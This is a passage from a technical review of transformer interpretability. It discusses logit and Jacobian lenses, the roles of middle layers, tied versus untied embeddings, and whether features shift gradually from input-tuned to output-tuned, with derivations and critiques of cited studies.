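Lys and colleagues don't name the metric, but they refer to accuracy and mark the highest scores as the best. The scores are unlikely to be perplexities, since the models' validation loss of about 3.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 27. If they are percentages, the gate raises them by 0.3 to 0.8 points and the fixed attenuation by 0.1 to 0.4. These gains are small, and with one score per condition it is hard to tell how much they would change with another random initialization.

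The intervention also removes more than the input token. If the attenuated layer is k, the final stream is

$$h_L = \alpha\Big(h_0 + \sum_{j<k} F_j\Big) + \sum_{j\ge k} F_j$$

where $F_j$ stands for what layer j adds. The embedding h₀ shrinks by the same factor wherever the attenuation takes place, but so does everything that earlier layers wrote. At the last layer, this includes the prediction that the model has built up so far. Since the final normalisation ignores the vector's length, attenuating the last layer amounts to amplifying that layer's own write.

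The attenuation affects the embedding alone only at the first layer, and an ordinary model can get the same effect there by learning a smaller embedding matrix. The first layer reads a normalised vector, so its output would stay the same while the embedding it is added to shrank. In a tied model the logits would shrink too, but the learned scale in the final normalisation could compensate. The benefit at the first layer must therefore come from how training proceeds, perhaps because the embeddings start at a better size. It doesn't show that standard transformers are unable to remove the input token.

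*Hyper-Connections* (2024) replaces the single residual stream with several parallel ones, and the model learns how much each block reads from each stream. This lets it drop the embedding while keeping what earlier blocks added. In a model with tied embeddings, about a billion parameters and four streams, trained on 500 billion tokens, the learned weights pass the embedding on to most layers but remove it from the final vector. According to the paper, leaving some of the input embedding there usually harms prediction, especially when embeddings are tied.

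This agrees with the gate attenuating the stream mainly at the last layer. It also suggests why attenuating it earlier might hurt performance, since most layers in this model use the embedding to some extent. A standard transformer has no such weights, so it can remove the embedding from the final vector only if its blocks write in the opposite direction, as the neurons in OPT do when they suppress the token that activates them.

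## The view that middle layers serve neither end

Most layers in a large transformer are far from both the embedding and the unembedding. In an 80-layer model, three quarters of the layers remain after setting aside ten at each end. In the middle of the Gemma 2 models, Arad and colleagues' input and output scores are both low, and Lys and colleagues got mostly meaningless tokens from the logit lens. Both results would make sense if these layers mostly build features of the context for later layers.

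### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues made an early case for this view. In four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, they skipped single layers or swapped two neighbouring layers, without retraining. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top-1 accuracy, which measures how often the most probable token is the right one. Most of the damage came from changes at the ends. Skipping or swapping the first layer ruined every model's predictions. Swapping the last two layers also ruined predictions in some models, but had little effect in GPT-2. In the middle, swapping two layers did less harm than skipping one.

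Neighbouring middle layers therefore don't depend much on each other's output, but we can't infer from this what they compute. If forty layers each turned the vector a fortieth of the way from the current token to the next, the model would probably also work without one of them.

Lad and colleagues ran a more informative test, training linear probes to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. At the peak, the logit lens still gave a very flat distribution over next tokens. So the stream contained the word's meaning in context before it contained a clear prediction, at least in the coordinates that W_U reads.

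From such results, and from earlier work by others, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | The first layer is indispensable, and early attention favours nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features that depend on context | Probes improve while predictions hardly do |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns these features into likely next tokens | Neurons that promote tokens appear, and the logit-lens distribution narrows |
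| Residual sharpening | Removes features that add noise to the prediction | Neurons that suppress tokens appear, and MLP outputs grow |

An account that divides features into input-tuned and output-tuned does not cover feature engineering. Features at this stage are not input-tuned, because the token "bank" can activate different ones in different contexts. They are not output-tuned either, because they don't yet favour particular next tokens.

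### Neurons that promote and suppress tokens

The evidence for the last two stages comes from the write directions of MLP neurons. For each neuron, Lad and colleagues computed $W_U\,w_{\text{out}}$, the neuron's direct effect on every token's logit. They call a neuron a prediction neuron if a few of these effects are extreme and mostly positive, and a suppression neuron if the extreme effects are mostly negative.

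In 16 models from five families, prediction neurons begin to appear around the midpoint. Their number peaks at about 85 per cent of the depth and falls in roughly the last tenth, where suppression neurons outnumber them. The best-performing Phi models have the most of both types, with nearly 15 per cent prediction neurons and 25 per cent suppression neurons per layer. These shares are several times those in GPT-2 or Pythia, so even in the late layers of those older models most neurons belong to neither type.

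The researchers also tested whether these neurons work as groups by training probes on 32 of them in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would be "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, but groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction.

Prediction neurons become more common in late layers, and output scores in Gemma 2 also rise there. But both measures rely on W_U, so they miss neurons that promote a token only through later blocks.

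### How much of the stream lies along the token rows

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, measured how closely the stream of Llama 2 aligns with the rows of W_U as a whole. They averaged the squared cosine between the stream and every row, and divided it by the same average for the rows among themselves:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_t \cos^2(h,u_t)}{\frac{1}{|V|^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s,u_t)}$$

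The token energy, E, is about 100 per cent for a typical token row. Any part of the stream that is orthogonal to all the rows adds nothing to the numerator of E, and the logit lens can't detect it, though later blocks may use it.

The experiment used prompts with one obvious answer, such as a list of French words with their Chinese translations that ends with "fleur" and an opening quotation mark. In the version with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, the stream at the last token went through three phases:

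| Layers | Token energy | Logit-lens distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 20% | Nearly uniform |
| 41–70 | About 20% | Concentrated, mostly on the English word |
| 71–80 | Rises to 30% | Concentrated, mostly on the Chinese word |

In the second phase of the "fleur" example, the logit lens returns "flower", which is neither the current token (a quotation mark) nor the Chinese character the model goes on to produce. Wendler and colleagues suggest that these layers represent the concept of a flower, and that the concept lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one because most of the training text was English. On this reading, the model doesn't first translate into English and then into Chinese.

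The token rows span the whole space, so no part of the stream is strictly orthogonal to all of them, and an energy of 20 per cent doesn't mean that a fifth of the vector lies along them. The figure should be compared with a baseline, the energy of a random vector, which would be about 100 per cent if the rows pointed evenly in all directions. In Llama 2 70B, a quarter of the principal components hold half of the rows' variance, which suggests a baseline of 85 per cent at most. The baseline would be much lower if the rows share a common direction, so the 20 per cent may be well below chance or close to it. The increase after layer 70 is easier to interpret. The squared energy more than doubles, from 4 to 9 per cent.

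A prediction can also be confident when the energy is low. After normalisation, the stream in this model has a length of about 90, and a typical row has a length of 1.5, so a token whose row has a cosine of 0.1 with the stream gets a logit of about 14. If the other tokens' logits are near zero, that token's probability is over 95 per cent. So a middle layer can strongly favour "flower" while most of its vector represents other things.

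### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, introduced by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, takes later blocks into account. Its matrix for layer ℓ averages the effects that a small change at position t has on the final stream there and at every later position t′, across positions and a thousand texts:

$$\bar J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(\bar J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

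The bar distinguishes this average from the Jacobian of a single block. Each token w also has a direction at each layer, $\bar J_\ell^\top u_w$. On average, the larger the stream's component along this direction, the more the model will favour w, at the current position or a later one.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They numbered layers from 0 to 100 by depth and sampled 25 of them, so the boundaries they report are accurate to about four points.

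In one example, Sonnet 4.5 has to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the middle layers return words such as "fruit", "imagine" and "orange", and the last few layers return the next token, "edly". When the model has to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the words at that token go from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" before switching to the next token. None of these middle-layer words describes the current token or the next one.

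Several statistics on larger samples of text divide the layers in the same way. In roughly the first third, the top tokens look like noise and almost never match the model's next token. From about layer 38, the lists concentrate on a few tokens, and the same token often stays at the top for several positions in a row. Near layer 92, the top token persists less, and it matches the next token much more often. The researchers call the three regions sensory, workspace and motor.

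They also measured how strongly the next MLP block responds to the lens's directions. For a unit vector v at layer ℓ, the gain is

$$\mathrm{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v)\rVert}{\operatorname{median}_r \lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(r)\rVert}$$

where r runs over random unit vectors. The gain of the lens's directions is near 1 before the middle region, rises to about 10 within it and falls again in the last layers. For the write directions of individual neurons in the preceding layer, it stays near 1 throughout. If the measure is representative, middle blocks respond much more to these directions than to what a typical neuron writes. It is only a rough guide, because it feeds the block one direction in isolation, whereas a real stream contains many.

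The region from 38 to 92 per cent of the network doesn't match the middle that other researchers describe. Wendler and colleagues place their concept phase between 50 and 88 per cent, while the feature-building stage of Lad and colleagues ends around the midpoint. Two of these studies therefore place abstract concepts in the third quarter of the network, where Lad and colleagues place early predictions. Both may be right, since prediction neurons are a minority and a layer can contain many kinds of features.

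### The noisy first third

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the early layers could mean either that the stream there contains no such concepts or that the lens can't decode them.

Their best evidence for a real boundary near layer 38 comes from an experiment that doesn't use the lens. They replaced a country's token embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", and varied the proportions. At each layer, they measured where the vector lay on the line between the vectors for the two unmixed countries. In early layers, its position followed the proportions of the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country or the other and switched sharply between them at a threshold proportion. So the model does process the token differently from about this depth, at least for country names.

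However, the lens also misses information that early layers contain. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) applies it to the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. At a country's own token, the lens ranks the country first or second from layer 1 on. For words in antonym and translation tasks, the correct word ranks only about 200th at layer 4. The vector still contains the information, because replacing the whole vector with another word's changes the model's answer to match in 80 to 88 per cent of cases.

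Zahedi and colleagues found that words with more dictionary senses tend to rank worse. They attribute this to averaging, because a word like "flat" has different effects depending on its sense, and these partly cancel in $\bar J_\ell$. A name has much the same effect in every text, so it loses less in the average.

Approximation error may be a further reason. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) calculated the error from replacing all later layers with one linear map. In Qwen3-8B, this error is largest in the early layers and shrinks towards the end, because one linear map approximates many layers less well than a few. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, describes the R-Lens, a variant by Blank and colleagues that limits the build-up of such errors and gives cleaner readings of early layers. However, the R-Lens did not improve the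 *U-Space* measure of uncertainty in early layers.

### Outputs in other coordinates

The middle layers are a harder problem. The lens defines every direction by its effect on present and future outputs, so any direction it identifies there is related to the output by construction. "Fruit" and "nine" might then be predictions after all, in coordinates that W_U doesn't decode directly.

The lens's direction for a word changes with depth. For 203 words in Gemma 3 4B, Zahedi and colleagues compared this direction with the word's row in W_U. The average cosine rises from 0.06 at layer 8 to 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. A feature that writes the lens's direction for "tea" at layer 8 would therefore look unrelated to "tea" under the logit lens.

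Training gives a more general reason to expect output-related directions in the middle layers. As derived earlier, the training signal for a block's write is a combination of rows of W_U carried back through the later blocks. The lens's direction for a token is that token's row carried back in the same way and averaged over texts. Middle blocks thus learn from signals closely related to the lens's directions. In this broad sense, everything a block learns serves the output, so the claim that middle layers serve neither end can't be true.

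Yan and colleagues go further and interpret the lens as an estimate of future outputs. Let f(h) be the average final vector, over the current and later positions, that follows from a middle vector h. If middle vectors had a Gaussian distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of f(h) from h, so the lens would predict what the model is about to output. They also found that a few pairs of positions dominate the average. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or a nearby one, especially in later layers, so much of the readout is short-term.

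Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that the stream's vectors are far from Gaussian, since a few coordinates can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They ask instead which directions survive the averaging. For a unit vector v, they split the strength of the lens's response into three factors:

$$\lVert \bar J_\ell\, v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

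The factor a is the average size of v's effect on the final stream. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. $\rho_\tau$ is high if the effect is similar at successive later positions, and $\rho_c$ is high if the effect is similar across texts. The topic of a document would have a high $\rho_\tau$, but a word's part of speech would not, because part of speech changes from token to token.

The lens is therefore biased toward lasting, general content, which makes the abstract words in middle layers less surprising. We should also expect part of the high MLP gain, because directions that later blocks amplify have a larger a. The fall in the gain near the end is consistent with this, because $\bar J_\ell$ approaches the identity there and the lens's directions become ordinary rows of W_U. But the bias toward lasting content can't be the whole explanation, because Gurnee and colleagues got qualitatively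 similar results with a version of the lens that counts only effects at the current position.

Editing experiments show more directly what a middle direction does. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B a list of countries and capitals that ended with "France", and replaced the lens's direction for "France" with the one for "Japan" at that token. At layer 20, this and similar swaps made the model output the new country's capital in 73 per cent of cases. The same swaps using rows of W_U worked in only 2 per cent.

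To make the model say "Tokyo" directly, the researchers instead added a direction for "Tokyo" at the last token. The row of W_U succeeded for at least 90 per cent of items from layer 7 on. The lens's direction reached that rate only from layer 28. (The additions were as long as the stream itself, and a derivative describes only small changes, which may explain part of the failure.)

The swap changed the answer to "Tokyo", although the lens labels the new direction "Japan". In this prompt, later blocks use the direction as information about the country and derive the capital from it. Describing the feature as promoting "Japan" would miss this. For antonyms and translations, however, the swap succeeded in at most 7 per cent of cases with either kind of direction.

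An experiment on attention heads also suggests that much of the lens's content in the middle layers isn't used to predict the next token. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1 per cent of middle-layer heads that most faithfully copy the lens's directions between positions. At the most affected layers, 67 per cent of the lens's top 25 tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86 per cent after switching off random heads. But the model's top prediction changed at just 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for random heads.

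The lens's directions also cover little of what the middle layers contain. About 25 of them are active at a time, and together they explain at most 10 per cent of the stream's variance, after subtracting what random directions would explain. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction can have a large effect on the output while explaining hardly any variance, so we can't judge how important these directions are from this figure. But it does mean that nobody has shown the other 90 per cent to be about future words, even in other coordinates.

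### What the two ends predict for the middle

The argument from the embedding and unembedding predicts little about the middle layers, because the influence of both weakens with distance. It allows features there to be tuned to neither end but doesn't require it. It also doesn't imply that a layer will represent "nine" on the way to "seven", or that abstract content will begin at 38 per cent of the depth rather than at 20 or 60.

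Features halfway through Gemma 2 score low on both the input and output measures. This would count against a theory that places every feature on a single scale from input-tuned to output-tuned, since such a theory would predict moderate scores on both. The argument from the embedding and unembedding still explains the features near each end, but it does not cover the middle. The content of the middle layers depends on the indirect terms of the gradient, and therefore on what later blocks have learned to read.

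## Whether tied embeddings cause or distort the shift

Arad and colleagues measured the depth gradient in two Gemma 2 models, which use one matrix as both embedding and unembedding. GPT-2, where nostalgebraist saw the input disappear after one layer, does the same. Tying could help cause the shift, because it gives the blocks a starting vector they have to move away from. It could also distort the measurements, because any list of tokens obtained through W_U is also one obtained through W_E.

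### "New York" without any blocks

In a model with no blocks, the score of token j after token i is the dot product of a row of W_E and a row of W_U (leaving out the final normalisation):

$$s_{ij} = e_i \cdot u_j$$

If the model ties its embeddings, $u_j = e_j$, so the score for a pair of tokens is the same in either order. For example, "York" after "New" scores the same as "New" after "York".

Each token also tends to predict itself. The score of "New" after "New" is the squared length of its embedding, and another token can score higher only if its embedding is longer. Suppose "New" has the embedding (1, 0) and "York" has (2, 0). After "New", "York" scores 2 and "New" scores 1. But after "York", "York" scores 4 and "New" scores 2, so the most likely text is "New York York York".

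Softmax doesn't repair this. If $Z_i$ is the sum of $\exp(s_{ij})$ over all tokens j, then $p(j \mid i) = \exp(s_{ij})/Z_i$, and the symmetry of the scores gives

$$Z_i\,p(j\mid i) = Z_j\,p(i\mid j)$$

In a long text generated by such a model, each token turns up in proportion to its Z. The equation then means that "New York" and "York New" occur equally often. "New New" or "York York" must also be at least as common as "New York", because $e_i \cdot e_j$ is never larger than the average of the two squared lengths. (Normalisation multiplies all the scores after a given token by one factor. This breaks the exact balance between the two orders but doesn't change which token ranks first.)

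An untied model can give "York" a high score after "New" and a low one after "York". Its embedding and unembedding matrices can store next-token statistics directly, though only approximately. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Onóna* that the log-probabilities from a single softmax form a matrix of rank at most d + 1, far below the size of the vocabulary.

In a model with blocks, the product of the embedding and unembedding matrices is still one term of the logits. Elhage and colleagues call this term the direct path, and expect it to supply the bigram statistics that the rest of the model doesn't already capture. In a tied model, the direct path favours predicting the current token again, so the blocks have to outweigh it at nearly every position.

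A single matrix $P$ between the embedding and unembedding tables is enough to break the symmetry, because $e_i^\top P\,e_j$ generally differs from $e_j^\top P\,e_i$. Either the first layer or a later one could therefore break it alone. The derivation gives a reason for features to shift from input-tuned to output-tuned, but it doesn't predict the depth at which they shift.

Untied models can have different embedding and unembedding tables, but training doesn't seem to exploit this fully. In Chang and Bergen's comparison, the trained tables alone matched bigram surprisal no better in the two untied Pythia models than in the tied GPT-2 small.

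### Tying with and without layers in between

In *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, Press and Wolf (2016) tied the input and output tables of word2vec, a method for learning word vectors. Its skip-gram version predicts a word's neighbours from the word alone, with nothing between the two tables. Goldberg and Levy had already argued against tying in this case because a word seldom occurs next to itself. Its score for itself should therefore be low, but a tied model can make that score low only by shortening the word's vector.

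Press and Wolf checked how well similarities between word vectors matched human judgments of how related the words are. On all five benchmarks, vectors from a tied word2vec model did worse than those from either the input or the output table of an untied one. On one benchmark, the correlations were 0.66 for the input table, 0.61 for the output table and 0.50 for the tied table.

They then trained a language model on the same text with two recurrent layers between the tables. On the same benchmark, the input table now reached only 0.26, while the output table and the tied table both reached 0.50. With layers in between, the tied table no longer scored worse than the better untied table.

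Tying also improved prediction in a larger recurrent model, lowering test perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 78.4 to 74.3. Training perplexity rose from 37.8 to 48.5, so the benefit came from less overfitting.

### Which role shapes the shared matrix

Press and Wolf found that a matrix used as both embedding and unembedding was more like an unembedding. In their larger recurrent model, the similarities between words in the tied matrix had a rank correlation of 0.77 with those in the untied unembedding and 0.45 with those in the untied embedding.

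Lopardo and colleagues found the same in transformers. They compared a tied and an untied training run of OLMo-1B, and the tied GPT-Neo 2.7B with the untied Pythia 2.8B. Separately trained models use different coordinates, so they first fitted a linear map from one matrix to the other. The table gives the average cosine similarity between each token's two vectors after this mapping.

| Matrices compared | OLMo-1B | GPT-Neo and Pythia |
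|---|---|---|
| Untied output and tied | 0.719 | 0.637 |
| Untied input and tied | 0.525 | 0.507 |
| Untied input and untied output | 0.574 | 0.518 |

The baseline for these figures is about 0.2 rather than zero, because a linear map between 2,048-dimensional spaces has enough free parameters to partly fit 50,000 random vectors.

The untied input and output matrices of OLMo-1B are only moderately similar even after the fit, so the two roles seem to favour different arrangements of tokens. According to Bertolotti and Cazzola's *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, input embeddings group words with similar meanings, and output embeddings group words that appear in similar contexts. These groupings often coincide, but not always. For example, "a" and "an" can follow nearly the same words, so their output rows should be similar, but their input rows need to differ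 because different words follow them.

The compared models differ in more than tying. The two OLMo runs used different versions of their training dataset. The dataset difference would probably reduce the tied matrix's similarity to both untied matrices, so it doesn't explain why the tied matrix is more similar to the untied output matrix than to the untied input matrix. Lopardo and colleagues also had only one training run per setting.

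A second measure counts how many of a token's ten nearest neighbours two matrices share. The tied OLMo matrix shares 73 per cent with the untied output matrix and 50 per cent with the untied input matrix. For Qwen3, the figures are 71 and 37 per cent, though the tied model has 4 billion parameters and the untied one 8 billion. GPT-Neo's tied matrix shares only 41 per cent with Pythia's output matrix and 37 per cent with its input matrix. Pythia's input and output matrices share 61 per cent with each other, so in this pair the overlap depends more on which model a matrix comes from than on whether it handles input or output.

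### Why the output side dominates

Press and Wolf derived an explanation from the gradients, which Lopardo and colleagues don't give. In the notation used here, the loss at one position has the following gradient for the row of token t in its output role:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_t} = (p_t - y_t)\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)$$

Every row of the tied matrix gets an update in its output role, because softmax gives every token some probability. A row gets an update in its input role only if its token occurs in the text. After "She poured the tea", the rows for "She", "poured", "the" and "tea" can change as inputs, while all 50,257 rows change as outputs. A rare token's row therefore gets most of its updates through its output role.

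Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded the input-side and output-side gradients of the shared embedding matrix separately. Over the first 1,000 steps, the output side contributed about 70 per cent of the total gradient norm.

The number of updated rows probably isn't the main reason for that figure. In running text, nearly every token is an input at one position and the correct output at the position before, so its input and output roles both produce large updates to much the same rows. Most other rows get only tiny updates, in proportion to their tokens' predicted probabilities.

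The length of the final vector may matter more. If we consider only the direct path and assume RMSNorm, the output gradient at one position exceeds the input gradient early in training by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{\lVert h_L\rVert}{\lVert W_U^\top(p-y)\rVert}$$

The denominator is about the length of one token's row. The blocks usually make the final stream longer than that, so the output gradient is larger. This estimate leaves out the gradients that pass through the blocks, and those gradients may be large.

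### Scaling up the input gradient

To test whether the imbalance shapes the matrix, Lopardo and colleagues retrained OLMo-1B with tied embeddings and the input gradient multiplied by 5. After 10,000 steps, or 20 billion tokens, they compared the matrix with the untied run's matrices at the same step.

| Tied model | Similarity to untied input | Similarity to untied output |
|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | 0.216 | 0.384 |
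| Input gradient multiplied by 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 |

Both changes go in the predicted direction, but they are very small. If the input gradient supplies 30 per cent of the total norm, multiplying it by 5 should raise its share to about two thirds, but the matrix stayed much closer to the untied output matrix. So the balance of gradients has some influence, but the experiment gives little reason to think it is the main cause of the resemblance.

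Part of the difficulty is that the untied input matrix had learned little by step 20,000. In the untied OLMo-1B, input embeddings still had an average cosine of 0.87 with their random starting values at that step, compared with 0.56 for output embeddings. A vector with a cosine of 0.87 to a random direction can have a cosine of at most about 0.5 with anything unrelated to it. At this stage, any trained matrix would look more like the untied output matrix than the untied input matrix.

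The researchers also report results after 1,000 steps, when the similarity to the untied input matrix was 0.172 without scaling and 0.173 with the input gradient multiplied by 10. Two random matrices of this size would score about 0.17 after being aligned with the best rotation, as these matrices were, so there was no detectable resemblance for the scaling to strengthen. With scaling, the similarity to the output matrix fell from 0.197 to 0.190.

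Scaling the gradient didn't improve the model. After 10,000 steps, its perplexity on Wikipedia text was slightly worse (36.6 compared with 35.7), and its results on other benchmarks were mixed.

### The tuned lens at the input

Using the tuned lens, Lopardo and colleagues found that a tied model starts further from its output than an untied one, even though it uses the same matrix at both ends. At the input of OLMo-1B, the divergence between the lens's prediction and the final one was about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied model. The gap lasted through the early layers and then gradually narrowed. The researchers conclude that the first layers of tied models contribute less effectively to the residual stream, but acknowledge that later layers may compensate.

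The gap was larger in the other pairs, at about 17 bits for GPT-Neo against 7 for Pythia, and 25 for the tied Qwen3 against 12 for the untied one. But these values are suspiciously high. A lens that gave all of GPT-Neo's 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 15.6 bits, if the final distribution comes first in the formula. A fully trained tuned lens should do at least this well, so the lens for GPT-Neo had probably not finished training.

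Unfinished training of the tuned lens could produce the gap by itself. If the learned map starts as the identity, the tuned lens starts as a logit lens. At the input of a tied model, a logit lens predicts the current token with near certainty, which is a very bad first guess for the next token. In an untied model, the first guess is also wrong, but less confident. After the same number of training steps, the tied model's lens would then still predict worse, even if the model's early layers worked just as well.

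Both OLMo-1B values are well below 15.6 bits, so that pair gives the best evidence of a real difference. But even for this pair, the lens measures how easily an affine map can turn an embedding into a prediction, not how well the first layer can recognise the token.

### Whether untying makes models better

If tying forced the early layers to work with badly suited embeddings, untied models should predict better. Controlled comparisons of transformers give only weak support for this. Chung, Févry and colleagues (2020) trained 12-layer masked language models on multilingual text in *Rethinking embedding coupling in pre-trained language models*. Untying raised the average score on six language-understanding tasks from 62.3 to 62.7, but slightly lowered the score on two of them. Lopardo and colleagues cite this as evidence that tying can harm performance, while Chung and colleagues conclude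 that untying alone makes little difference.

Chung and colleagues found a larger effect when they changed the size of the output embeddings. With input embeddings fixed at 128 dimensions, the average score rose from 56.6 with 128-dimensional output embeddings to 60.2 with 768 dimensions and 61.8 with 3,072. They discard the output embeddings before fine-tuning, so the benefit must come from what the other layers learned. They say that larger output embeddings keep the last layers from specialising too much in the training objective. This supports the idea that the unembedding shapes the layers next to it.

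In small next-token models, untying has sometimes made prediction slightly worse. *Leviathan* (Batley and Saha, 2026) compared a tied model with 407 million parameters to an untied one with about 611 million. After 8.4 billion tokens, the tied model had a loss of 2.784 and the untied one 2.801. The gap had shrunk from 0.178 early in training to 0.017, so the untied model might have overtaken the tied one with more data. Luo and colleagues also found that the loss was higher without tying, by 0.006, in a model with 142 million parameters. Both comparisons used a single random seed.

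Batley and Saha got a better result, a loss of 2.724, by computing the input embeddings with a small learned function and leaving the output table separate. In their largest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, the function reduced perplexity by 81 per cent for tokens that occur less than once in ten million, but by under 3 per cent for the most common ones. Rare tokens' rows get the fewest updates as inputs, but the function shares parameters between tokens, so a rare token can benefit from updates for others.

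Whether a current model ties its embeddings depends mostly on the parameter savings, which matter most in small models. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 are exceptions, because they are untied at every size.

### The shift in untied models

Tying is neither necessary nor sufficient for an early conversion. Chang and Bergen found the large turn in the first layer in untied Pythia as well as in tied GPT-2. Gemma 2 2B is tied, but its current token often stays visible for six layers or more.

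The shift with depth also seems to occur without tying, though the evidence comes from different measures. On the input side, Dooms and Wilhelm's lookup vectors for the current token helped less at layer 20 of the untied Pythia 1.4B than at layer 12, as expected if deeper features depend less on that token. On the output side, Lad and colleagues reported that neurons promoting particular tokens appear from about the midpoint in models including Pythia.

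The argument from the two ends predicts both findings because it holds whether or not the embedding and unembedding matrices are the same. Tying them changes which directions the tokens occupy at each end, and therefore how much the blocks have to change the direction of the residual stream.

### How the input score depends on tying

Tying may affect the measurements more than the features. Arad and colleagues' input score measures whether the tokens that activate a feature are among the 20 tokens its write direction most promotes through W_U. In a tied model, a feature that writes a direction close to the embedding of "Delta" automatically has "Delta" among those 20, but the same feature in an untied model might not.

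This is an inference from how the score works, and Arad and colleagues' results can't be used to test it because both of their models are tied. But the geometry of untied models supports it. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) found that in several untied models, each token's embedding is largely orthogonal to its unembedding. In the untied OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.012 between the two.

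In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.02 in size, so many unrelated tokens would have a cosine above 0.012. If the other rows were random, a feature that wrote exactly the embedding of "Delta" would rank "Delta" roughly 15,000th out of 50,000. Its input score would be close to zero, even if it activated only on "Delta".

Such features probably exist in untied models. *Kronecker Embeddings* reports that in six language models, some tied and some untied, the nearest neighbours of a word's input embedding are mostly the same word with different capitals, spacing or punctuation. For "run" in the untied DeepSeek-V3, the top five are all such variants. A single read direction could therefore pick out all the spellings of "Delta" or "primary" in untied models too, but the logit lens might not show what the feature responds to.

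Untying the embeddings could also change the output score. If an untied model stores some next-token statistics in its embedding and unembedding tables, the embedding of "primary" would point partly towards the unembedding row for "school". A feature that wrote this embedding could then have "school" on its list. Amplifying the feature would make the model produce "school", as it did in Gemma, but in the untied model this would count towards the output score, so the same kind of feature would look input-tuned in a tied model and output-tuned in an untied one.

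Tying alone doesn't explain why the input score declines with depth in Gemma 2, because Arad and colleagues used the same matrix at every layer. Late features in these models do activate on tokens other than the ones they promote. The high scores in early layers, however, may depend on tying. In an untied model, the input score could be low at every layer, and someone who saw only those scores might wrongly conclude that the model had no input-tuned features.

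The late rise in output scores should be more robust to whether the embeddings are tied, because training shapes the last block's write directions through the rows of W_U regardless of which matrix embeds the input.

A direct test would make two lists of tokens for each feature of an untied model, such as Llama 3.1 8B. One list would come from W_U, as before, and the other from the rows of W_E closest to the feature's write direction. If early features scored high with the second list and low with the first, the usual input score would be missing them because it uses W_U. Low scores on both lists would be harder to interpret, since even the first blocks can write information about a token in directions unlike its embedding. Counting how many different tokens activate each feature would avoid this problem, because it requires neither matrix.

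## Whether the shift is gradual or a change between distinct types

Plots of the depth gradient show one value per layer, so the shift from input-tuned to output-tuned features looks continuous. The shift could be continuous in three senses, any of which can be true while the other two are false. Average scores could change smoothly with depth. Many individual features could be partly input-tuned and partly output-tuned. The coordinates of the residual stream could also drift smoothly, so that the direction for "tea" at layer 20 is closer to the one at layer 21 than to the one at layer 40.

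### Ten features per layer

In a hypothetical network with 11 layers of ten features each, every input-tuned feature has an input score of 0.9 and an output score of 0, and every output-tuned feature has the reverse. All ten features in the first layer are input-tuned, and each later layer has one fewer input-tuned feature than the layer before, so the last has none. The average input score then falls in equal steps from 0.9 to 0, although no feature has an intermediate score.

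In another hypothetical network, all ten features of a layer have the same scores, which change gradually from layer to layer. The averages are identical to those of the mixed network, but every feature in the sixth layer scores 0.45 on both measures.

The spread within a layer distinguishes the two networks. If a share q of the features in the mixed network is input-tuned, the standard deviation of the input score is

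$$0.9\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

which is 0.45 in the sixth layer. In the blended network it is zero everywhere.

In the mixed network, the median input score drops abruptly, unlike the average. It is 0.9 in the first five layers, 0.45 in the sixth and 0 in every later layer. A median that declines gradually therefore means that scores vary within each type, or that there are more than two types.

Medians can also make a layer with a mixture of feature types look tuned to neither input nor output. Suppose a layer has four input-tuned features, four output-tuned features and two that are neither. Six of the ten have an input score of 0, so the median input score is 0. The median output score is 0 for the same reason. Arad and colleagues plot medians, so the low scores in Gemma 2's middle layers could partly come from a mixture in which neither type has a majority.

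### Features near the axes

In a plot of input score against output score, the blended network's features would lie along a diagonal between the axes. Arad and colleagues' plot for Gemma 2, which pools all layers, looks more like the mixed network's, with most features close to one axis. About 60 per cent of the features have an output score below 0.01.

This is the best evidence for distinct types, but the scores would push features towards the axes even if tuning were a matter of degree. The output score is nearly a probability, and softmax turns moderate differences between logits into probabilities near 0 or 1. If x is how far a token's logit lies above the level at which its probability is one half, then

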